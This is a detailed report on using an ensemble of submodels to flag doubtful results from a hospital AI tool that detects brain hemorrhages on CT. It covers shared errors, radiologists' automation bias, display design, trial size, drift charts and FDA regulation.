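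Age is an obvious place to look for such differences at Stanford. In the detailed analysis of 281 scans, brain volume, patient age and head rotation were the best predictors of full agreement on scans without a hemorrhage. Older patients tend to have smaller brains and more calcium deposits, so their flag rate could easily differ from that of younger patients. For each group, a hospital needs to know both how many flags appear and how often results with full agreement are wrong.

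### Reducing shared errors and finding the rest

The most direct remedy is to train the submodels on different data. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) describes an extension of the theory by Littlewood and Miller, in which two development methods, A and B, can find different inputs difficult:

share of inputs on which both fail = average θ for A × average θ for B + covariance of the two θs

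Unlike the variance in the earlier formula, the covariance can be negative. Suppose two networks again have an 80% error rate on 10% of scans and a 2% error rate on the rest, but a different 10% is hard for each. They are then both wrong on 0.35% of scans, compared with 0.96% if their errors were independent and 6.44% if the same scans were hard for both.

To get this benefit, a hospital would need scans from different sources, not just more from the same collection. Meding and colleagues trained networks on separate samples of one photograph collection, and the networks' errors still overlapped as much as with the other changes. Scans from other hospitals, labeled by other experts, should reduce the overlap more. But if those hospitals' patients or scanners are very different, the submodels may become less accurate locally and produce more false alarms.

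Fang and colleagues suggest training future submodels on synthetic scans of difficult cases, including subtle bleeds, look-alikes, image artifacts and a wider range of patients, but they haven't tested this. It could be a cheap way to supply examples that real datasets lack, and a submodel that learned to detect fainter bleeds would disagree with the tool more often when the tool missed one. But developers can only simulate difficulties they have thought of, and if all five submodels train on the same unrealistic scans, they could all learn the same new error. Extra practice on faint bleeds might also make them report blood too readily, which would cause many false alarms where bleeds are rare.

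A separate detector for unfamiliar scans could warn about a new scanner or an unusual implant even when all the submodels agree. It would probably find few of Stanford's unanimous failures, though, because a tiny bleed can occur on an otherwise ordinary scan. As in the outlining tests by Zenk and colleagues, recognizing unusual scans and finding errors are different tasks, so the detector would be a useful addition to the submodels but can't replace them.

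The submodels could also output more than yes or no. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that when all the models in an ensemble are wrong, the failure can still be detected if their wrong answers differ. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that are all wrong must agree. The cleared tool at Stanford also lists suspicious slices. If the submodels did the same, the software could flag a positive result when they pointed to different parts of the brain. This might expose some of the 21 unanimous false positives, although nobody has tried it. It would not help with the 117 unanimous misses, because a negative result has no location to compare.

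Whichever of these a hospital adopts, it still has to measure how many shared errors remain, and it can't do so from the votes alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that methods for estimating error rates without labels usually assume independent errors and fail when models share them. The hospital therefore needs experts to reread a random sample of the scans on which all the submodels agree, because an audit limited to flagged scans would never include a shared error.

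Auditing unanimous positive results takes relatively few scans because so many of the results are wrong. Based on the Stanford counts, about a third of them would be false positives at 5% prevalence, so a sample of 100 would measure the rate to within about 9 percentage points. Only about 0.9% of unanimous negative results would be missed bleeds, and measuring such a low rate to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,300 scans. An audit would need about 2,600 scans from each of two patient groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that one has twice the rate of the other (1.8% compared with 0.9%).

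Finished radiology reports can reduce this work. If a report describes a hemorrhage but the tool and all five submodels found none, the hospital has probably found a shared error without any rereading. But the reports won't include bleeds that the radiologist also missed, so the sample still has to include scans that the radiologist and all the models called normal.

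## What radiologists do with a flag

The accuracy studies stop at the moment the flag appears. To benefit the patient, a radiologist still has to notice it, look at the scan again and reach a better diagnosis, and Fang and colleagues assumed at Stanford that this would always happen. For missed bleeds, the benefit of a flag is:

bleeds saved = missed bleeds with a flag × (radiologist's chance of overlooking them without the flag − chance with the flag)

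In every 10,000 scans at 5% prevalence, the Stanford monitor would flag about 37 bleeds that the AI missed. If radiologists would overlook a fifth of those bleeds without the flag and a tenth with it, the flag would help them catch only about four more. Both fractions are hypothetical, because nobody has measured them for this kind of monitor. Experiments with other AI displays give some idea of how radiologists respond, and some of the results are worrying.

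### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

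| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers worked without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Any memory of the first round should have raised sensitivity in the second. The readers also searched these images slightly less, with 0.44 fixations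 per second instead of 0.47.

By contrast, on the 14 cases where the tool gave a false positive, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The tool displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and in one published example the scores were only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of ten readers marked a false positive on that mammogram without AI, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, though the study didn't test this.

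The set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, so these figures don't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI support improved cancer detection. But the pattern of errors is a problem for a monitoring ensemble, because readers coped well with the tool's false positives and badly with its misses, while the Stanford monitor is much better at flagging false positives than misses.

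A green "high confidence" signal could make radiologists more likely to overlook what the AI missed. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, warns that a clean AI result may already be the riskiest situation for a missed cancer, because it can suppress the radiologist's normal search. A green signal would add a reason to stop looking. Of the 532 bleeds that the cleared tool missed at Stanford, about 100 would get a red signal and 117 a green one. If green made radiologists overlook a bleed as often as red made them find one, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

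The opposite failure is alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many false alarms stop responding to any of them. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) describe a similar effect in clinicians who have to sort through an AI tool's false positives.

With the strict Stanford thresholds and 5% prevalence, about 3% of scans would get a flag, which seems tolerable. But only about one in five flags on negative results would be justified, so radiologists could learn to dismiss them. A reader study of 60 or 100 scans is too short to show whether they would.

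### Three zones for mammograms

Dratsch suggested to Medical Xpress (2023) that showing the probability of each AI output could reduce automation bias. A study by Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do, presented at the 2026 RSNA conference, tried something similar to the green, yellow and red signals. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the study's three zones for screening mammograms. The rule-in zone contains positive AI results that the software classifies as reliable, and the rule-out zone contains reliable negative ones. In the uncertain zone, the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

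| | Unassisted | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, positive predictive value and AUROC did not differ significantly.

The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%, but 95% fits the other numbers better. If half of the mammograms showed cancer, the table implies a specificity of about 76% unassisted, 66% with standard AI and 88% with the zones. A sensitivity of 93% would push the last of these above 100%. With a smaller share of cancers, 93% becomes possible, but only if specificity rose so much that the lack of a significant difference would be surprising. (This treats the averages as if they came from one reader, so it is only a rough check.)

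The negative predictive values also show that the test set had a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, where nearly all negative readings are right. The study may have been small. Its three sensitivities exactly match 37, 44 and 57 detections out of 60, which could come from three radiologists who each read 20 cancers. Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases, and Bahl told him that larger reader studies are needed.

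The article also doesn't explain how the software decides that a result is reliable. Either an ensemble or a single network's score could produce such zones, so the study isn't yet evidence for using agreement among submodels as a confidence signal.

Most of the improvement probably came from the rule-in mark persuading radiologists to accept positive results that they would otherwise have dismissed. Unassisted, they missed 38% of the cancers. If they still missed 38% of those in the uncertain zone when assisted, the zone could have contained at most 13% of all the cancers, even if they found every cancer elsewhere. The uncertain mark could account for most of the improvement only if it made them read much more carefully.

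This suggests reserving the green signal for positive results, where it can help a radiologist who is too skeptical.

### Other experiments with displayed confidence

Low confidence seems to change behavior more than high confidence does. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence significantly reduced users' trust and agreement and made them take longer, while high confidence raised trust only slightly. If the same holds for hemorrhages, a red signal would do more good than a green one would do harm. But lower agreement is useful only when the AI is wrong, and a change in trust doesn't necessarily make diagnoses more or less accurate.

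People can accept a model's errors even when they are shown its uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) gave five medical experts a model's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores. When the model was wrong, the experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty, much like cases where submodels make the same error and the signal shows green.

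Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a display based partly on an ensemble. Five fold models each outlined the infected area on MRI 30 times, with different connections randomly switched off, and a colored map showed where the results were uncertain. Nine physicians reviewed 30 outlines, half of them with the map:

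| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues chose ten of the 30 outlines for their low quality, and a good warning should lower trust in those. They count the higher trust as a benefit, but the published averages mix good and bad outlines, and the study didn't measure whether physicians found more errors. The quality rating also rose, which is a bad sign because the map doesn't change the outline. The physicians may have found the software more impressive, in which case the faster reviews were less careful. Trust rose most among residents, by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 among the most senior physicians.

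An older experiment did measure accuracy. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 suspicious breast lesions. Their accuracy was 75.0% without AI and barely changed, to 75.3%, with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the network. Adding the network's answer and its softmax score raised accuracy to 77.8%, but the two appeared together, so it is unclear how much the score contributed. The radiologists reported that they reconsidered when the network showed a certainty of 70% to 80% and a plausible heatmap, although it was right on only about 73% of the lesions.

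Explanations also have mixed effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study in which heatmaps reduced automation bias among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes another, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with advice from language models. Readers used the advice better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82), perhaps only because confident advice was more often right. Better-written justifications made them more likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 1.71). A monitor that explained its green signals in fluent sentences could likewise make readers more likely to accept wrong signals.

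Less experienced readers are easier to mislead with numbers as well. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of decisions when the AI's cancer risk estimate was sound, but in only 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. AI can also reassure residents without changing their reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents made 2,230 mammogram readings. After they saw the AI result, their confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings, only their confidence changed.

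### Predicting when the radiologist will disagree

Sanchez and colleagues propose a different warning signal. A model trained on past comparisons between an AI tool's findings and radiologists' final reports could predict, for a new X-ray, whether the radiologist will reject the tool's answer. They studied DrAid, a chest X-ray tool used at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam, and compared its findings with the final reports for 9,775 patients, after removing unlabeled cases from an initial 10,569. They report an average disagreement of 6.5% per finding, although the rates they list for individual findings average 5.3%.

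Submodel agreement and a disagreement model could complement each other, because submodels trained on diagnoses predict the disease, whereas a disagreement model would predict whether a radiologist will disagree with the tool. Radiologists worked with the tool's findings on the screen, and one of them labeled more than 99% of the X-rays. If that radiologist habitually accepted a certain kind of error, the disagreement model would learn to predict agreement and give no warning, but the submodels might still catch the error. Conversely, if all the submodels mistake calcium for blood but radiologists routinely overrule the tool on such scans, a disagreement model could learn to flag them.

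The team simulated the disagreement model with weighted coin flips instead of training one, and estimated its effect on workload using guesses for how long each action takes. The effect depended mostly on false alarms. When the model wrongly predicted disagreement for 1% of the findings on which the tool and radiologist agreed, the workload fell by about 10%. When the false alarm rate was 10%, the workload rose by 12%. Raising the share of true disagreements that the model caught from 30% to 95% made little difference. The simulations did not measure whether radiologists would make fewer mistakes.

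### Color, hiding, second readers and the worklist

A colored mark beside the AI result is the least disruptive option. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with radiologists and AI experts about chest X-ray tools. The participants wanted task-relevant information that didn't clutter the screen or disrupt their own reading of the image. A red mark on doubtful results, with no green mark on the others, fits this well. However, the radiologist still sees the doubtful answer and may be influenced by it before noticing the mark.

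Hiding the doubtful answer avoids this. In the design by Sanchez and colleagues, an urgent finding with predicted disagreement appears only as a question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report, and the software doesn't reveal what the tool concluded. This approach also hides correct answers. If a tool sends no message for a negative result, the screen has to state that the AI had no reliable result, because otherwise a radiologist couldn't distinguish a hidden "no hemorrhage" from an ordinary one.

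The hospital could also delay every AI result until the radiologist has recorded a first impression. This keeps the AI from influencing the initial search, even when the submodels all agree on a mistake, but it takes extra time on every scan. It also defeats the purpose of triage alerts, which are meant to get urgent scans read sooner.

A second radiologist helps when the first is also likely to be wrong. Using more than 40,000 past screening mammograms, a Dutch study tested letting AI alone decide the cases it was certain about while two radiologists read the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that this lowered workload by 38% without changing recalls or cancer detection. Results the AI was certain about could still be wrong. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman with an early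 cancer whose AI result would have counted as certain and negative. The first radiologist had also called the breast normal, and only the second found the cancer.

For head CT, a second reading of only the flagged scans would be practical if about 3% of scans are flagged. Sanchez and colleagues recommend asking the second reader a neutral question, without showing them the AI's answer or the first radiologist's. The second reader is then less likely to repeat a mistake made by either.

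In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tried the reverse arrangement, in which the AI is brought in when the radiologist is unsure. Four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 cases. Their combined AUROC rose from 0.83 unassisted to 0.88 when the more suspicious of the radiologist's and the AI's assessments was generally used. This arrangement can help radiologists who recognize when they are unsure, but not those who confidently overlook a bleed.

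Reordering the worklist changes only when a radiologist reads a scan. It is most useful for flagged negative results. At 5% prevalence, about one in five of these patients has a bleed by the Stanford figures, so their scans should not wait at the back of the queue. Scans with a flagged positive result should keep their priority. These results are usually false positives, but about 11% of the patients have a bleed, which is about twice the average.

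### What a prospective trial would measure

A trial should compare at least three displays: the AI result alone, the result with red flags, and the result with both red and green signals. Without the third display, nobody could tell whether green signals cause additional misses. The hospital should use each display for whole shifts or longer. If it switched the monitor on and off from scan to scan, radiologists couldn't tell whether a missing flag meant agreement or no monitoring.

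The main outcome should be the accuracy of the final report. *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* explains why the AI's own errors are a poor substitute. If the calculation ignores the doctors' mistakes, deferring every case looks best. The best threshold for the combined system depends on how good the doctors are, so a threshold that suits neuroradiologists may be wrong for residents on a night shift.

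To find out why accuracy changed, the trial should also record:

- how often radiologists follow a wrong AI result with a red flag, a green signal or no signal
- how often a false alarm makes them abandon a correct diagnosis
- how long they spend on flagged and unflagged scans
- whether their response to flags weakens over several months.

The diagnoses used for scoring have to come from experts who haven't seen the AI result, the flag or the original report. The source of these diagnoses can change how much AI appears to help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students classify 50 knee X-rays with and without AI. When answers were scored against the public dataset's labels, the same kind used to train the AI, accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two residents then graded the images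 independently and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The participants weren't radiologists, but the scoring problem would be the same. A hemorrhage trial needs a rule, fixed in advance, for faint streaks that the experts can't classify.

The biggest obstacle to a trial is its size. Suppose that radiologists overlook 5% of bleeds and flags reduce this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 6,700 patients with bleeds per group, or about 135,000 scans per group if 5% of scans show a bleed. Assigning whole shifts to each group would raise the number further. A reader study with many difficult scans could measure the effect on accuracy using far fewer scans overall, and a smaller prospective trial could measure reading time and alarm fatigue in ordinary work.

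## Running the monitor in a hospital

Before a trial can start, a hospital needs a way to send each head CT to six models instead of one and show the radiologist the result in time. Neither the preprint nor the policy brief by Fang and colleagues gives the processing time per scan, the running cost or any results from live use. In the brief, they call this kind of monitoring "both feasible and valuable to implement", but its feasibility is hard to judge without that information.

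### From the scanner to the screen

When the man who fell leaves the CT room, the scanner sends his images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists read them. A routing program recognizes a head CT and sends one copy to the primary model and another to the monitor's server. Both copies should contain the same series of images. A single head CT often produces both thick and thin slices, and if the primary model gets one set and the submodels get the other, the submodels may disagree with it for that reason alone.

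At Stanford, the tool received the original files, and only the submodels' copy went through preprocessing. A preprocessing mistake affects all five submodels. For example, if the cropping cuts off the edge of the skull, none of them can detect a thin streak of blood there.

The five submodels then analyze the scan in parallel. Each one moves a 30-slice window through the scan, so scans with more slices take more computation. If the window moves 15 slices at a time, a 35-slice scan takes two positions and a 150-slice scan takes nine, for a total of 10 or 45 calculations across the five submodels.

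Stanford's training server used NVIDIA L40 graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Running the networks should need much less hardware than training them, but Fang and colleagues don't give a minimum. At 100 scans a day, a new scan arrives every 14 minutes on average, so even a slow server could keep up most of the time, but scans would queue for the monitor when many patients arrive at once. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that reading delays are also more common at those times and on night shifts.

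The software can sometimes decide whether to flag a result before the slowest submodel finishes. Under the Stanford thresholds, it flags a positive result if at least three of the five submodels disagree with it, and a negative result only if all five do. One "no hemorrhage" vote therefore rules out a flag on a negative result, and three matching votes determine whether a positive result is flagged. A green signal always requires all five votes.

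All of this should finish before the radiologist opens the scan. The monitor has the least time for positive results, because a triage tool moves them up the worklist. The Stanford flags also worked best on these results. Holding back the tool's alert until the monitor finishes would delay care for patients with real bleeds. It seems better to send the alert at once and show "check in progress" beside it, so nobody mistakes an unfinished check for agreement.

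The flag also has to appear next to the result it refers to. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist reading a chest CT with three AI tools. One writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a score in its own worklist, and the third requires a separate login. A flag in a fourth place would be easy to miss, but putting it beside the AI result may require the vendor's help.

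### Setting thresholds on local scans

The Stanford thresholds suit one tool at one hospital, and in the prostate study the best threshold for the spread of predictions differed greatly between hospitals. A new hospital therefore needs its own labeled scans to set its thresholds. It can collect them during a silent period, when the software records agreement but radiologists see no flags.

Labeling consecutive scans would be wasteful. By the Stanford figures, 1,000 scans at 5% prevalence would include only about 13 flagged positive results and 18 flagged negative ones. A cheaper method is to run the tool and the submodels on 10,000 stored scans, which takes no labels, and sort the scans by the tool's answer and the agreement level. Two answers and six levels make 12 groups. Experts could then label 50 scans from each group, or all of them in the smaller groups, for a total of at most 600.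 This would measure the tool's accuracy in each full group of 50 to within about 14 percentage points, or more closely where nearly all the results are right. Weighting the groups by their size then gives the expected number of flags and false alarms for any threshold. (Finding rare bleeds among unanimous negative results still takes the larger audit described earlier.)

The order for a scan usually shows which department the patient is in, so the software can apply a different threshold in each. At 30% prevalence, about two in three of Stanford's flags on negative results would be justified, compared with one in five at 5%. A hospital might show these flags on the inpatient wards and omit them in the emergency department. It should base this choice on its own prevalence rather than the department's name, since the preprint's results section mixes up the departments, as the press coverage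 does.

Thresholds also go out of date. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) recommended rechecking a tool after any change in hardware or software. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that a manufacturer can agree on a plan for future updates with the FDA and then make those updates without a new application for each one. The tool can therefore change without a new clearance, so the hospital's contract should require notice of every new version.

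After a software update, the hospital can rerun its labeled scans and compare the old and new answers. Those scans are of little use after a scanner change because they came from the old machine, so experts have to label some new ones.

### Watching agreement over time

Between these checks, Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement levels by day, week or month to detect drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. Agreement can be calculated without any diagnoses.

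Factories use control charts for this purpose. The chart has a line for the expected value and limits on either side, and a point outside the limits prompts an investigation. At Stanford, all five submodels agreed with the cleared tool on about 55% of the test scans. If a hospital expects the same share and does 100 scans a day, the standard deviation of the daily share is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

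Three standard deviations below 55% is about 40%, and three above is about 70%. A day with full agreement on 40 or fewer of the 100 scans would set off a warning. If nothing had changed, this would happen by chance about once every year and a half.

Daily points detect a sudden collapse quickly but are slow to reveal a small decline. Weekly points, each based on 700 scans, have a lower limit of about 49%:

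| True share with full agreement | Average wait for a warning, daily points | Average wait for a warning, weekly points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 days | 19 days |
| 45% | 5 to 6 days | 7 days |
| 40% | 2 days | 7 days |

A hospital could keep both charts. These waits are calculated as if scans were independent and every day were alike. Weekends may bring more injuries and fewer follow-up scans, so the hospital should set the limits using several months of its own data.

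A point outside the limits may mean that the vendor has updated the tool, that a fault has affected the submodels, or that the patients or scanners are different. Rerunning a fixed set of stored scans can narrow down the cause. If the tool gives different answers than before, the tool has changed. If a submodel gives different answers, the fault is in the monitor. If all the answers are the same, the new scans must differ from the old ones, and separate charts for each scanner and department may show where.

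Only labels can show whether the tool has become less accurate, because agreement can also fall when the tool improves. For example, an update might let the tool find thin bleeds that the submodels still miss.

Some changes barely move the agreement chart. Based on the Stanford counts, the rate of full agreement would be about 54% at 5% prevalence and 55% at 30%, so a sixfold rise in bleeds would not show up. The share of positive results would rise from 6.5% to 20.5%, so it would be useful to chart that too. Chow and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Venugopal and colleagues that includes both tracking a tool's predictions over time and comparing them with those of two similar models.

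### How departments monitor AI now

Few departments seem to do anything this systematic. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The researchers had sought out radiologists with experience or an interest in AI, so the result may not apply to other departments. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

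The most common method in the interviews was comparing past AI results with finished reports by hand. Only one radiologist described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports. Some departments had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but one participant objected that people often click it for errors but not for normal results. A monitoring ensemble avoids that bias because the software records an agreement level for every scan.

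Participants complained most often about time and money. One radiologist had done the work without pay or recognized hours. Another said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. Participants also lacked a definition of an "AI adverse event", so they didn't know which mistakes to report.

AI vendors have begun to sell monitoring services. Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026) describes a service, announced in November 2026, that shows breast imaging sites how Lunit's mammography AI is performing over time. This could spare a hospital much of the work of collecting statistics. But the service tracks trends rather than flagging individual patients' scans, and Lunit is assessing its own product.

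### Who should be responsible

Most of the radiologists in the interviews wanted hospitals and vendors to share responsibility, and one participant said that vendors shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework". A hospital has a duty of care to its patients and already holds the scans and reports. A vendor has a legal duty to monitor its product after sale and knows far more about the software, but privacy rules may keep it from seeing the patient data it needs.

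In their May 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues argue that individual hospitals can't handle monitoring alone. They propose that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. A vendor with several AI applications would designate at least one core system to enforce safety standards across all of them. An independent body might oversee the monitoring. For radiology, they suggest the American College of Radiology (ACR), which accredits imaging facilities and is developing an accreditation process for AI.

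The word "enable" could mean anything from releasing scores and version numbers to hospitals, which would cost vendors little, to building an ensemble for every product, which would cost far more. A vendor's own submodels would also probably be less independent of the product than a hospital's. The proposal for one core system is hard to reconcile with the Stanford method, which needs separate submodels for each task.

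Accreditation looks more practical because the ACR already has some of the tools for it. Chow and colleagues describe its guidelines for adopting AI safely and its Assess-AI registry, which is meant to monitor the performance of imaging AI across the United States. An accreditor could require a hospital to show its thresholds, its audit of unanimous results and how it responded to the last warning on the control chart.

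The main objection is cost. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's emphasis on oversight throughout a product's life favors vendors that are ready for regulation and speeds up market consolidation. Requiring vendors to provide ensembles would probably add to this, since large companies can spread the expense over more customers. Paragon Health Institute proposes concentrating extra surveillance on AI whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. The case for such scrutiny is strong for a hemorrhage tool and weaker for one that estimates bone age.

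The other obstacle is the need for labeled scans for each application. Fang and colleagues concede that this could exclude hospitals with little labeling capacity or computing power. They call for research on whether such hospitals should retrain the submodels, recalibrate them or add a little local data. Requiring every hospital to run an ensemble would be premature until that question is answered. One participant in the British health service suggested that regional imaging networks could create labeled test sets together. A network could also share the submodels, though each hospital would still have to check its own thresholds.

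### Regulation in late 2026

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to monitor devices after release for problems such as drift. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two large trade associations considered the draft at least partly redundant.

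The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had placed it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. The final version would still only make recommendations to manufacturers, so it wouldn't require a hospital to run a monitor.

Other changes are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in late October that a senator had released draft legislation to give the agency new powers over AI.

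The monitor may need FDA clearance. AI counts as a medical device if it is intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The monitor analyzes a patient's images and shows a radiologist how far to trust a diagnosis, so it would probably count as a device if a company sold it. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyzes medical images. There is a stronger case for exempting a control chart that only the quality team sees, because it is further from diagnosis. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* acknowledges that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device.

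A monitor that a hospital builds for its own patients is a harder case. In RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb proposes that Congress create separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He thinks this AI should be neither regulated like a commercial device nor left unregulated. Until the rules are clearer, a hospital should get legal advice before showing radiologists a flag. Meanwhile, it could run the submodels silently and use the agreement levels for quality control.
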